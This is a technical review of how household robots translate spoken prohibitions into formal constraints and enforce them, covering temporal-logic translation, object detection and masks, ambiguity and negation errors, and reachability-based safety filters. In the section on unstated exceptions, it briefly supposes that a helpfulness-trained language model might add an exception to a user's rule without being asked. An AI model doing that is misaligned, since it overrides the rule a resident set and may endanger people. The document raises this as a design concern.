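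Both models run in data centres, and a resident may not want a robot to send them remarks made in the bedroom. Schön and colleagues built a translator small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. It builds each formula by choosing among fixed options rather than generating text, so every formula is grammatical. It scored 80.0%, 95.4% and 66.3% on the same benchmarks, and took about a second per instruction, or seven and a half seconds for the varied logic. But it produces a formula without clarification from the user, even when nobody could interpret the sentence with confidence. GPT-4o tended to respond with questions in the test by Feng and colleagues, which is safer for household rules.

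All of these tests give the model the terms it uses to build its formula. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured how much supplying the terms matters. They separated the logical structure of a sentence from the task of matching its phrases to things the robot knows about, such as "long chair" to "bench". When they replaced the phrases with placeholders, the best system got the logical structure of every sentence right in all three of their scenarios. When it also had to find the phrases and match them to known objects and actions, its accuracy dropped to between 46% and 60%.

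These were small models by current standards, and a better matching method closed most of the gap. In *GinSign* (2025), English, Walker and colleagues trained a small model to choose the action from a list, then choose only among objects that fit that action. Accuracy rose to 93–98%. The list has to exist before the user speaks, though, and the method does not handle numbers or time limits. A manufacturer could put "mat" on the list, but only the household could add an entry for "the thing my sister left here."

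The results of Zhan and colleagues count against avoiding these translation errors by leaving the rule in English and asking a language model whether each plan complies. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge sequences of actions in a simulated home. It correctly labelled 95% of the safe sequences but passed or misdiagnosed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones. When an agent revised its plans using this model's feedback, the share of safe sequences rose by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when the feedback came from a program checking formulas. The experts had written those formulas, though, so the program's advantage would shrink if a model had translated some of them wrongly.

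### From the specification to a region

The system by Santos and colleagues has no separate specification. The user's words go straight to OWLv2, the open-vocabulary detector, and the software turns its answer into a region in four steps:

1. OWLv2 receives the current camera image and every command the user has given so far, and draws a box around whatever matches.
2. A depth camera provides the distance to each pixel in the box, and the software discards pixels beyond a set distance from the robot.
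3. The software projects the remaining pixels onto the floor.
4. It adds the resulting patch to the failure set, which initially contains the walls and furniture from the SLAM map.

The third step is ordinary camera geometry. If a pixel lies in column $u$ of the image at depth $z$, its sideways distance from the camera's line of sight is

$$X = \frac{z\,(u - c_x)}{f}$$

where $c_x$ is the column at the centre of the image and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a point 300 columns to the right of centre and two metres away is one metre to the right. The robot's own position and heading then fix the point on the map. The last step is a union of sets, where $o^t$ is the current image, $\ell^{0:t}$ the commands so far and $\phi$ the detector:

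$$\hat{\mathcal{F}}^{\,t+1} = \hat{\mathcal{F}}^{\,t} \cup \text{proj}\big(\phi(o^t, \ell^{0:t})\big)$$

Each step loses information. A detector finds things in a picture, so it cannot use "while I'm exercising" to limit when the region applies. The box also covers more than the object, as Santos and colleagues acknowledge, and it changes with the user's wording. If a mat of 180 by 60 centimetres lies diagonally in the view of an overhead camera, the smallest upright box around it is about 170 centimetres square and covers 2.9 square metres, although the mat covers only 1.1. From a robot's lower viewpoint, the corners of the box may contain a chair leg or the floor behind the mat.

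The distance limit causes the opposite error. It keeps the software from marking distant free floor as forbidden, but it also leaves the far end of a large rug unmarked. This is partly why the inferred regions overlapped rather poorly with the true ones in the simulations. Santos and colleagues found that this did little harm to the robot's behaviour, which depends mainly on what is nearby. The union can only add to the failure set, so if the detector once mistakes a doormat for the exercise mat, the doormat stays forbidden.

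### Masks and object maps

Feng and colleagues replace the box with a mask of the object's own pixels, which they get by combining two models. CLIPSeg finds whatever matches a free-form description, but the edges of its mask are blurry. Mask2Former divides the whole image into regions with sharp edges but cannot find an object from such a description, so the software keeps the Mask2Former regions that overlap sufficiently with CLIPSeg's mask.

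The depth camera turns the masked pixels into points in three dimensions, and the robot merges them over time into a separate model of the object for each constraint. It can therefore remember where the mat is after the camera turns away, and can build up the shape of a large rug from several views. The software flattens each model into a map of the floor and calculates the distance $d(x)$ from the robot's state $x$ to the object. For a spatial exclusion with buffer $b$, the failure set is

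$$\mathcal{F} = \{x : d(x) - b \le 0\}$$

"Be quiet around the bed" needs a failure set that depends on speed as well as position. Leaving out the rate of turn, and writing $v$ for the robot's speed, it is

$$\mathcal{F} = \{x : \max(d(x) - b,\; v_{\max} - v) \le 0\}$$

The maximum is zero or less only if both terms are, so the robot breaks the rule only when it is both too close and too fast. With the values in the template above, a robot half a metre from the bed may move at 0.1 metres per second but not at 0.5. The formula as printed in the paper subtracts the buffer after taking the maximum, which would forbid the robot from even standing still half a metre from the bed. The version here therefore applies the buffer only to the distance.

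Feng and colleagues compared masks with boxes in simulation, using the same safety filter for both. In 20 runs with rules such as avoiding a rug or a swimming pool, an overly large forbidden region kept the robot from reaching its goal in 45% of runs with boxes and 5% with masks. The robot also kept to the rule in every run with masks, compared with 70% of runs with boxes. For a household user, failures to reach the goal may matter nearly as much as violations, since an owner whose robot keeps getting stuck will probably delete the rule.

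The difference was smaller for rules about going underneath things, such as a table or a patio umbrella. The robot succeeded in 92% of runs with masks and 80% with boxes. Boxes can't represent "beneath", but projecting the box around a table down to the floor happens to forbid the space under it.

The simulations gave the robot perfect knowledge of its position and noise-free depth readings, so they probably overstate how well both methods work. Feng and colleagues also tried one instruction, "don't go under the standing desk", on a real robot in a cluttered office. The box again covered too much space, and the robot ran out of time. With masks, the robot reached its goal even though reflective monitors disturbed the depth readings and its estimate of its position drifted.

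Masks also introduce errors. If Mask2Former merges a thin mat with the floor, the overlap with CLIPSeg's region may be too small, and the constraint will omit the mat. If the robot's estimated position drifts, the forbidden region shifts with it. Flattening the object model discards height, so the software cannot distinguish a shelf that the robot could pass beneath from a box on the floor. Feng and colleagues also assume that the surroundings stay still, and they did not test what happens when someone moves the mat.

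The object field holds only a description, so "rug" would match both the heirloom and its cheap copy. The owner would have to point to the right one or describe where it lies.

Neither system can switch the mat region on and off. "Exercising" describes an activity, but both perception methods detect objects, so the robot would need either another model to recognise the workout or a signal from the user when it starts and ends. Software would then have to add the mat to the failure set and later remove it without removing the walls. This is easier with Feng and colleagues' object maps, which store each constraint separately, than with Santos and colleagues' method, which merges every new patch into a single set.

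## Ambiguous wording and what it does to the robot's behaviour

A sentence may fit more than one rule, so a robot can protect the wrong rug even if it translates every sentence correctly and recognises every object. *CATWAY* (2026), whose test set pairs clear kitchen instructions with ambiguous ones, counts a phrase as ambiguous only if it matches at least two objects in view, the choice between them changes what the robot does, and a sensible assistant would ask. Under this definition, a vague phrase like "the mat" is clear enough in a home with one mat.

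*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) sorts unclear requests to service robots by whether the object, the place or the type of help is uncertain. Unlike a request, which ends once the robot has carried it out, a prohibition stays in force, so it can also be unclear about when it ends and what would justify breaking it.

| What is unclear | Instruction | Possible meanings | Result of a wrong guess |
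|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "Stay off the rug" | The heirloom, or its cheap copy | The robot drives over the heirloom |
| Extent | "Keep out of the exercise area" | The mat, or the whole corner with the weights | It runs into a barbell, or leaves half the room dirty |
| Degree | "Don't go near the cot" | Half a metre, or two metres | It wakes the baby, or never cleans the nursery |
| Duration | "Don't go in there" | This afternoon, or ever | It interrupts a nap, or gives up on the bedroom |
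| Purpose | "Avoid the mat" | Someone is training, or the mat must stay clean | It dirties the mat after the workout, or never returns to it |
| Negation | "Vacuum everything but the mat" | Clear to people, but a model may miss "but" | It vacuums the mat |
| Exceptions | "Never go on the mat" | Always, or except in an emergency | It keeps away from someone who needs help |

### Which rug

A robot that has to fetch "the cup" must pick one cup. A robot that hears "stay off the rug" can stay off every rug in the house. If the phrase could refer to any of the regions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, the robot can forbid all of them:

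$$\hat{\mathcal{F}} = R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_n$$

Avoiding every rug the user might mean protects the right one, as long as it is among the candidates, so prohibitions have a cautious default that requests lack. If the candidates are an heirloom and a copy of it, only the copy goes uncleaned unnecessarily, but if there are eight candidates, the robot can't do much vacuuming.

When the wording could refer to more than one object, software built for requests may pick one. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) examines the 12 worst plans from its best system. In five of them, the system had asked a sensible question, such as which of two keyboards the user meant, and a simulated user had replied "don't know". After three rounds, the planner chose an object arbitrarily. A person who gets the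 wrong keyboard will notice at once, but a person whose robot is avoiding the wrong rug may not find out until it has left wheel marks on the one they wanted protected.

People often leave the listener to work out which object they mean. In *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone assistants, 12.85% of older adults' instructions used references such as "this page" that made no sense without the screen. Another 19.28% were indirect, such as a complaint that the sound was too low. The comparison instructions from existing benchmarks contained neither kind. At home, someone might say "I've only just washed that one", which implies a constraint without giving a command or naming the object.

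Language models handle indirect requests fairly well. A care-home robot described in *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) succeeded in 84 of 90 spoken trials, including requests like "I'm thirsty", while a keyword system succeeded in 44. The robot's few errors came from ambiguous phrasing that led to a plausible but wrong action. The trials used only nine instructions, each repeated ten times.

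Planners do worse when people leave out details that a human listener would not need. Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *VagueBench*, shortened 1,303 household instructions, for example by cutting "from the fridge" out of "take the cup from the fridge". Three annotators had to agree independently that each shortened instruction kept its meaning and was unambiguous in the scene. Six systems' success rates fell by an average of 8 percentage points, and the best system, GPT-4o, dropped from 49.1% to 39.5%. The falls were larger than this average in a breakdown by type of omission. Replacing an object's name with an indirect reference cut success from 33.3% to 13.0%, and describing a place less precisely cut it from 39.5% to 21.0%.

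On a real robot arm, "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table" worked in five of ten trials, and "put the earphones on the table" in one. The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, so the drop would probably be smaller with current ones. GPT-4o returned an empty plan for about 19% of the short instructions, up from 10%. An empty plan is fairly safe when the user wanted a cup, because the robot does nothing. But if the robot extracts an empty constraint from "not on that one", it carries on without the restriction.

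Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025), in *REI-Bench*, found a similar weakness in language models small enough to run on a robot. When they replaced names with phrases that depend on the earlier conversation, such as "the heated one" for a potato, success rates dropped by between 7.4% and 36.9%, usually because the planner lost track of the object. Yet the same models could work out what the phrase meant when asked separately, and they planned better when they first restated the instruction in clear words. This supports having the model write down a specification before it plans movement.

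Answers from the user help even more. The planning system in *OntoPlan* (2026) reached the goal in eight of ten ambiguous tasks when a user answered its questions, and in one when it got a fixed automatic reply. The decision to ask is therefore important, although users would soon tire of a robot that always asks.

### How far the exercise area extends

A user and a robot can agree on the object and still disagree about where it ends. Santos and colleagues tested this by describing the same forbidden region in different words. In the simulated home gym they used "Avoid the…" followed by "floormat and weights", "free weights area", "workout room" or "exercise station". In a hallway with an expensive rug they used "Don't drive over the…" followed by "carpet", "expensive rug", "rug" or "rug in the hallway". The simulator provided the true region $\mathcal{F}^*$, and they compared it with the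 region the robot had inferred by the end of the run, $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$, in two ways:

$$\text{area ratio} = \frac{|\hat{\mathcal{F}}|}{|\mathcal{F}^*|} \qquad\qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|\hat{\mathcal{F}} \cap \mathcal{F}^*|}{|\hat{\mathcal{F}} \cup \mathcal{F}^*|}$$

The bars denote area. An area ratio above 1 means that the robot has marked too much floor as off-limits, and a ratio below 1 means too little. IoU (intersection over union) measures overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match.

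"Floormat and weights" gave an area ratio of 0.83, while "exercise station" gave 4.04 and covered most of the room. In the hallway, the ratio stayed close to 1 whatever the wording. The hallway phrases all contain "rug" or "carpet", which are objects with clear edges that a detector can draw a box around. "Exercise station" describes a place by what people do there, and the image doesn't show where that place ends, which is probably why the detector marked such a large area.

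A vaguer phrase made the robot more cautious here, so the immediate result was less floor space for the robot to use rather than an injury. The precise phrase restricted the robot too little. Its ratio was 0.83, so at least 17% of the region that the person wanted to protect was still open to the robot.

An area ratio near 1 doesn't prove accuracy either, because it depends only on size, not position. Suppose a rug covers four square metres, and the robot marks two of them plus two square metres of bare floor. The area ratio is 1, but the IoU is 2/6, or about 0.33. A wrong size also limits the IoU. A region four times the target's size can't have an IoU above 0.25, even if it covers the whole target.

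The IoU scores were low in both scenes. Santos and colleagues attribute this to the distance limit in their software, which leaves the far end of a large region unmarked. In the hallway, the extra area in the corners of the detector's boxes may have made up for some of the missing area, which would keep the ratio near 1 even though the overlap was poor. The experiment used one detector and four phrases in each of two scenes, so it shows that wording can matter a great deal, but not how often it would in real homes.

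Masks remove one source of error by leaving out the extra floor that a box includes. When Feng and colleagues tested rules about going beneath things, oversized regions kept the robot from its goal in 16% of runs with boxes and in none with masks. But a mask follows a visible outline, and an exercise station doesn't have one. Feng and colleagues' rules mostly concerned rugs, cars, tables and other things with edges, so nobody knows whether masks would have lowered the 4.04. With either method, a resident will probably get a better region by saying "the mat and the weights" than by saying "my exercise area".

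### How near is near

Words like "near" and "careful" leave the language model to choose a number, and a small change in the number can take up a lot of floor. For a rectangular mat with area $A$ and perimeter $P$, a margin of width $b$ on all sides gives a forbidden area of

$$A + Pb + \pi b^2$$

"Don't go near the mat" can reasonably mean staying half a metre away or a metre away. A mat of 180 by 60 centimetres covers about 1.1 square metres. A half-metre margin keeps the robot out of 4.3 square metres, and a one-metre margin keeps it out of 9.0, nearly half of a 20-square-metre living room.

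"Careful" is harder, because it doesn't even specify which quantity to change. Near the stairs it might mean slower or further away, and near a sleeping dog it might mean quieter. Feng and colleagues tested rules with different amounts of vagueness, running each instruction five times:

| Type of rule | Example | Runs | Reached the goal safely | Kept the rule | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
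| Not beneath | Avoid going beneath the table | 25 | 92% | 100% | 8% |
| Slow down | Move slower around the bed | 30 | 90% | 93% | 3% |
| Distance | Stay away from chairs | 10 | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| Combined | Avoid the table, move slowly on the carpet | 15 | 73% | 93% | 20% |
| Vague intent | Be extra careful near stairs | 10 | 60% | 100% | 40% |

In all four failures with the vague instructions, the robot never reached its destination. In two, the forbidden region was too large. In the other two, the safety filter kept overriding the planner although a safe path existed, so the wording may not have caused the failure. Each run also had a 35-second limit, so a robot that moved slowly past the stairs and arrived in 50 seconds would count as a failure, even though many owners would consider it careful.

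The perfect score for keeping the vague rules needs similar caution. It means the robot kept to the constraint the researchers had in mind when they wrote "be extra careful", but a parent with a crawling child might have meant something stricter. The test also used only two vague instructions, one of them the remark about falling fruit, so the 60% could easily have been higher or lower with a different pair.

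Some successes didn't require understanding the instructions. A version of the robot that accounted only for ordinary obstacles succeeded in 52% of the runs with "beneath" rules, presumably because its path often didn't lead under anything. It succeeded in only 10% of the runs with rules about slowing down, and in none of the runs with distance rules or vague instructions.

The results for combined rules suggest a problem for homes with many constraints. If each rule on the route independently had a 90% chance of letting the robot finish properly, two rules would leave an 81% chance and five would leave 59%. With only 15 runs, the measured 73% for combined rules is compatible with this estimate. Real rules are not independent, and most journeys would meet only a few of them, but a household that adds one careful-sounding rule a month could gradually stop its robot from completing journeys.

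### How long, and why

"Don't go in there" doesn't specify how long the robot should stay out. If the speaker has just put a child to bed, it probably means "until she wakes up", which the robot could store with the weak until operator as ¬in_bedroom W awake. If the speaker keeps private papers in the room, it means the permanent rule G(¬in_bedroom). A robot that wrongly chooses the permanent rule never enters the bedroom again, and the owner may not realise that the room is dusty because of a remark made months earlier. Wrongly choosing the temporary rule lets the robot in as soon as the child is awake, even though the owner wanted it to stay out permanently.

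The experiments so far provide almost no evidence about such mistakes. Feng and colleagues gave every simulated instruction at the start of a run and ended the run after 35 seconds, so no rule had time to expire. Santos and colleagues add forbidden regions and never remove them, in effect treating every instruction as permanent.

The reason behind an instruction often settles how long it lasts. The two possible reasons for "avoid the mat", a workout and a clean mat, lead to different formulas:

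$$\text{training:} \quad G(\text{exercising} \rightarrow \neg\text{on\_mat})$$

$$\text{cleanliness:} \quad G(\neg\text{on\_mat})$$

During the workout, the robot behaves the same under both constraints, but only the first lapses when the workout ends. Watching the robot during the workout would not show which formula it had stored, so a user could reasonably believe it had interpreted the instruction correctly and then find wheel marks on the mat that evening.

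On paper, the second formula looks like the safe choice, because a robot that is never on the mat is certainly not on it during a workout. That only holds while both rules concern exactly the same patch of floor. Someone who swings their arms needs space beyond the edge, so the training rule should really forbid near_mat and not just on_mat. The cleanliness rule would then let the robot pass five centimetres from the person's head. To cover both purposes, the robot has to store both:

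$$G(\neg\text{on\_mat}) \wedge G(\text{exercising} \rightarrow \neg\text{near\_mat})$$

The purpose behind the same spoken sentence also determines what counts as a violation. If the person is training, a robot arm reaching over the mat is as bad as a wheel on it. If the mat must stay clean, an arm may reach across it with a dry towel but not with a dripping cup. The owner might also want a freshly cleaned robot vacuum on the mat, in which case even G(¬on_mat) is wrong and the rule should apply only to dirty wheels.

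The simplest remedy is for the speaker to give a reason for the request. If they don't, the robot may be able to use past behaviour. Aliasghari and Nejat have a VLM suggest several things that an unclear request could mean. Their software scores each suggestion for how well it fits the situation and for how likely this user is to want help with such a task, then multiplies the two scores. It learns the second score by comparing what the user does alone with what they ask the robot to do. The user makes the final choice.

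A robot could treat prohibitions in a similar way. If someone in sports clothes says "avoid the mat" at seven every morning, they are probably about to train. But people give far fewer prohibitions than requests, so the robot would have little history to learn from. It would also need to be more certain to lift a rule than to keep one, because leaving a mat uncleaned for a day is a smaller mistake than a collision.

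### When the model misses the "not"

Almost every constraint contains a negation, and vision-language models have long handled negation badly. According to *Bi-MCQ* (2026), the 2025 paper *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* found leading models close to chance on tests with negated descriptions. Later results are better but still poor. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested five small open models on two-choice questions, such as which animal is not standing. The models scored between 51.0% and 73.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

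Advice on how to read each type of question raised the scores of all five models, in one case from 65.1% to 79.1%. The models also struggled when the wording excluded something without using "not", "no" or "without". GPT-4o scored only 56.6% on those questions. The instruction "Keep off the mat" also excludes something without using any of those words.

Newer commercial models have not fully solved the problem. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. On questions about images, the rates were around 40% and 30% respectively. The questions are odd enough that a person might also answer "Madrid", assuming that "not" was a slip. But the open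 models in the study also repeated their original answers more often when they had been more confident of them, which is more worrying for a robot. A robot that is very sure which object is the mat might be especially likely to ignore the "not" before the word "mat".

How much a negation lowers a robot's success rate depends on which part of the system interprets it. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, perform worst. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three VLAs on instructions such as putting any food except the chips on a plate. One, π0.5, succeeded with 92.8% of ordinary instructions but only 2.6% of negated ones. All three failed every time the instruction ruled out a place to put something. On a real robot arm doing household tasks, π0.5 succeeded with 91.6% of ordinary instructions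 and 12.4% of negated ones, and it failed all 50 negated trials of the cooking task.

Extra training brought π0.5 to 88.5% in simulation and 88.8% on the real arm, with almost no loss on ordinary instructions. Li and colleagues did this without recording any new robot movements, by teaching the model to treat "any food except the chips" like "the hamburger". However, they adapted it to negated instructions chosen beforehand. Personal constraints are by definition not chosen beforehand, so these results are weak evidence of how the model would handle a resident's new rule.

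A robot that stores constraints separately from its controller is less vulnerable to a missed "don't". When a user tells the system by Santos and colleagues "don't drive over the rug", the detector only has to find the rug, and the software then forbids whatever the detector finds. The software would therefore also forbid the rug if the user said "you can go on the rug now". In the system by Feng and colleagues, the language model reads the whole sentence and passes only the object's description to the vision software, so at least one component could distinguish permission from prohibition.

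Neither design helps when the negation is part of the description, as in "stay off the mat without the towel on it". Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *What "Not" to Detect*, found that detectors tend to treat "person with skateboard" and "person without skateboard" as the same. On a standard benchmark, OWL-ViT, the predecessor of the detector that Santos and colleagues used, scored 10.7 out of 100 for descriptions of what is present and 6.4 for descriptions of what is absent. Grounding DINO, another detector, scored 20.1 and 22.5, so absence is not always harder, but all these scores are low. Special training raised Grounding DINO's score for absence to 29.7. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mastering Negation*, report that such models may pick out the opposite object, such as the black cat for "the cat not in black". For now, a resident would do better to describe the mat by a feature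 it has, as in "the blue mat".

In a formula, the position of the negation matters as much as its presence. G(exercising → ¬on_mat) keeps the robot off the mat throughout every workout. If a model puts the sign at the front instead, the result is

$$\neg G(\text{exercising} \rightarrow \text{on\_mat}) \;\equiv\; F(\text{exercising} \wedge \neg\text{on\_mat})$$

This formula requires only that the robot be off the mat at some moment during some workout. The robot could satisfy it in the first second and then drive over the person's legs.

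### Exceptions that nobody mentions

People rarely state exceptions when they give a rule. Someone who says "never go on the mat while I'm exercising" has probably not considered what the robot should do if they collapse there. A safety constraint holds whatever task the robot is doing, so the robot can't simply decide that helping matters more. The exception has to be part of the constraint:

$$G((\text{exercising} \wedge \neg\text{fallen}) \rightarrow \neg\text{on\_mat})$$

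This formula makes the person's safety depend on whether the perception system can tell a fall from a sit-up. In both cases the person is lying on a mat and may be groaning. If the robot mistakes a sit-up for a fall, it drops the constraint while the person is on the floor and least able to get out of the way. If it misses a real fall, it obeys the constraint and stays at the edge.

Whether the robot should cross depends on what it can do there. A robot vacuum can't help anyone up, and it could call an ambulance from the hallway. A robot with arms might bring a phone or an inhaler within reach, perhaps without going onto the mat. So the best rule for many household robots may be to raise the alarm, with no exception that allows crossing. A resident who had thought about it might well agree, but a language model trained to be helpful could add the exception without being asked.

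When the robot doesn't know which rug the user means or how many metres to keep away, it can avoid more of the floor and lose only some usefulness. This caution doesn't work in a possible emergency, where both staying away and going in can hurt someone, so no reading of the instruction is safe by default.

Developers can't list every exception in advance, and *ADAPT* (2026) treats such unstated conditions as a main cause of failure in household planning. *AM-Bench* (2026), which covers software agents and not robots, includes a test that omits a constraint from the instructions. The agents finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but broke the missing constraint in every task they finished. A high completion rate can therefore hide the problem, although the violations are unsurprising if nothing hinted at the constraint. A robot's owner could find the house tidy every evening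 and learn about a missing exception only when someone falls. Other people in the home may also want to make exceptions, such as a carer who needs the robot beside the mat, and the robot then needs a way to decide whose instructions to follow.

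## How a new constraint changes the robot's motion

Once the robot has added the mat to its failure set, its planner can look for a route around it. To stay off the mat, a moving robot also needs enough room to stop or turn.

Suppose a robot drives straight at a rug at speed $v$, and its brakes can slow it by at most $a$. It travels $v^2/2a$ before it stops. At 1 m/s, with braking of 1 m/s², that is half a metre. If the robot is 40 centimetres from the rug at that speed, it isn't breaking any rule yet, but it will end up 10 centimetres over the edge whatever command the software sends next. At half the speed, it needs only 12.5 centimetres to stop.

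The software has to account for the robot's speed and heading as well as its position. A fixed half-metre border around every forbidden region would be too wide for a slow robot, which would leave a strip of dirty floor around the rug, and too narrow for a faster one. It would also restrict a robot that is already driving away from the rug.

A robot also needs room to turn. The simulated robot used by Santos and colleagues cannot stop, because its speed must stay between 0.1 and 1 m/s. It can turn by at most one radian (about 57 degrees) per second, and a disturbance such as wheel slip may push it off course at up to 0.1 m/s in each direction. With these limits, a robot heading straight for a long edge must start turning about a quarter of a metre away, even if it drops to its lowest speed immediately.

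### Finding the states where it is too late

Santos and colleagues use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that finds the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. It starts from the function $g$, which is zero or negative inside the failure set, and computes a value function $V$:

$$V(s) = \max_{\text{actions}}\ \min_{\text{disturbances}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ g(s_t)$$

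$V(s)$ is the lowest value that $g$ will ever reach if the robot starts in state $s$, acts as well as it can and meets the worst disturbance. For the robot braking in front of the rug, $g$ is the distance $d$ to the edge, there is no disturbance, and

$$V(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

From a metre away at 1 m/s, $V$ is 0.5, so the robot can still stop half a metre short. From 40 centimetres away at the same speed, $V$ is −0.1. The unsafe set is all states where $V$ is zero or less. It contains the whole failure set, plus the states from which the robot is not guaranteed to stay out of it.

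Most cases have no such neat formula, so the software divides the possible positions and headings into a grid. It sets $V$ equal to $g$ everywhere and then updates every point repeatedly:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \min\{\, g(s),\ \max_a V(s') \,\}$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$ under the worst disturbance. The first pass finds the states from which every action leads directly into the failure set. The second adds the states from which failure is unavoidable within two steps, and the passes continue until the values stop changing. The grid grows very quickly with the number of quantities that describe the robot. With 100 values for each quantity, a wheeled robot's position and heading need a million points, while an arm with seven joints needs a hundred trillion.

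The safety filter then follows a simple rule:

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{the nominal policy's action} & \text{if } V(s) > 0 \\ \text{the action that does most to raise } V & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In front of the rug, the second line makes the robot brake fully. In practice, Santos and colleagues have the filter intervene while $V$ is still slightly above zero, which leaves a margin for network and motor delays. The filter works with any nominal policy, including a neural network that nobody fully understands, because it requires only the set of unsafe states.

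If the robot starts outside the unsafe set, this rule guarantees that it never enters the failure set. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the robot moves and a correct limit on disturbances. As *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out, it also depends on a well-specified failure set, which the user's sentence supplies.

### Updating the filter with a new rule

When the user forbids the mat, $g$ changes at the mat, and $V$ changes there and in the surrounding states. The software could recompute $V$ from scratch, but this is slow. Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, measured average times of 21 to 52 seconds on a desktop computer for a simulated vehicle like the robot above.

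Warm-starting shortens the calculation by using the old $V$ as the first guess instead of $g$. Most of the old values are still nearly right, since a mat in the living room does not affect braking in the kitchen. In tests by Bajcsy and colleagues, warm-starting cut the average calculation time to between 4 and 26 seconds, and updating only the states near the change cut it to about one second. The gain depends on the problem. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) found warm-starting only 1.6 times as fast as a fresh start in the examples in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*.

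Herbert and colleagues also proved that the result depends on whether the old values were too high or too low. A new constraint can only make states less safe, so the old values are either too high or still correct, and the updates bring them to exactly the values that a fresh calculation would give. When a user lifts a constraint, the old values may be too low, and the updates are not guaranteed to raise them all the way to the correct values. The result is still safe, but the robot may keep avoiding floor that it is now allowed to use. In one deliberately unrealistic example, a bad first guess left every state marked as unsafe.

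This over-caution may be minor in practice. The robot in the study by Bajcsy and colleagues treated all unseen space as an obstacle and stopped treating an area as one when its sensors revealed free floor, which is mathematically similar to lifting constraints. Warm-starting left at most about 1.1% of states wrongly marked as unsafe.

Because Bajcsy and colleagues treated unseen space as an obstacle, each update made the safe set larger, and the old filter remained valid while the new one was being prepared. A spoken prohibition makes the safe set smaller, so until the update finishes, the robot is still using a filter that allows it onto the mat. An instruction given when the robot is already close may therefore come too late.

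### What the filter changed in two homes and on a real robot

Santos and colleagues compared four versions of their robot in the simulated home gym and the hallway with the expensive rug. Two versions had only the planner, and two also had the reachability filter. In each pair, one version used only the obstacles on its SLAM map, while the other also used the region inferred from the user's words. Before setting off, the robot received the instruction "Avoid the free weights area" in the gym and "Don't drive over the rug" in the hallway.

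| Version | Stated constraint | Time the filter was active (gym, hallway) | Cost to goal (gym, hallway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with map | Broken in both | No filter | 1.83, 3.39 |
| Planner and filter with map | Broken in both | 0%, 12.4% | 1.95, 3.40 |
| Planner with map and language | Broken in both | No filter | Collision, 3.19 |
| Planner and filter with map and language | Kept in both | 23.8%, 61.7% | 2.10, 4.06 |

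The cost to goal is based on the robot's distance from its destination, averaged over the journey, so lower is better. Only the filter that used the instruction respected both the physical obstacles and the stated constraint. Adding the region to the planner's map was not enough, as the third row shows. In the gym, that version found no way around the exercise area and collided. In the hallway, it slowed, found no other path and drove over the rug.

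This failure is partly due to this planner, which ignores disturbances and gives obstacles only a finite penalty. A planner that treated the rug as a hard limit might have stopped in front of it. But the filter is meant to compensate for a poor planner, and it did so in this case.

With the new constraint, the safety filter controlled the robot for 62% of the hallway run, compared with 12% when it protected only the walls and furniture. The filter applies the action that best avoids the forbidden region, regardless of the destination, so long interventions slow the robot's progress. The cost to goal was 15% higher in the gym and 20% higher in the hallway than with the planner that used only the map. Choosing each action also took longer, at 0.11 seconds instead of 0.03 in the gym and 0.17 instead of 0.08 in the hallway.

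Santos and colleagues tested three of the versions on a real wheeled robot with the instruction "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". With the planner that used only a map, the robot drove through the taped area and reached its goal in 17.6 seconds. With the planner that also used the instruction, it avoided the tape but hit a physical obstacle. With the language-informed filter, it avoided both and arrived in 26.2 seconds, 8.6 seconds later than with the map alone. The filter was active for 29% of that run.

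Most owners would accept nine extra seconds to protect a rug. But Santos and colleagues kept the start and goal fixed and reported no success rate over repeated runs, so their results show that the method can work but not how often. The forbidden regions also stayed still, whereas a person who is exercising would move.

### Other kinds of safety filter

Reachability is one of several methods for enforcing a stated constraint, which differ in how they incorporate a new rule and in what they guarantee.

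| Filter | Response to a new constraint | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Updates $V$ | The robot never enters the failure set | Accurate motion model, limited disturbances |
| Sampling-based prediction | Includes it in the next simulation | None | None |
| Control barrier function | Adds an inequality | A robot that starts safe stays safe | Some possible action always satisfies every inequality |
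| Temporal-logic monitor | Extends the formula | The sequence of actions never breaks the formula | The software knows which statements are true |
| Learned filter | Takes it as an input | Usually none | Training covered similar constraints |

Feng and colleagues chose sampling-based prediction because it has no value function to update. At each step, their software generates 50 possible sequences of commands, simulates where each would take the robot, and scores each by its worst moment. It then refines the best sequence with another round of sampling. The safety score is

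$$V^{\text{safe}} = \max_{u_0, \dots, u_{H-1}}\ \min_{0 \le k \le H}\ l(x_k)$$

where $u_0, \dots, u_{H-1}$ are the commands, $x_k$ is the state after $k$ steps, and $l$ is the smallest margin to any constraint. This resembles the reachability value, but it covers only the next $H$ steps, leaves out disturbances and considers only a sample of the possible sequences. A new rule changes $l$ and takes effect at the next step. The rule can also be a speed limit.

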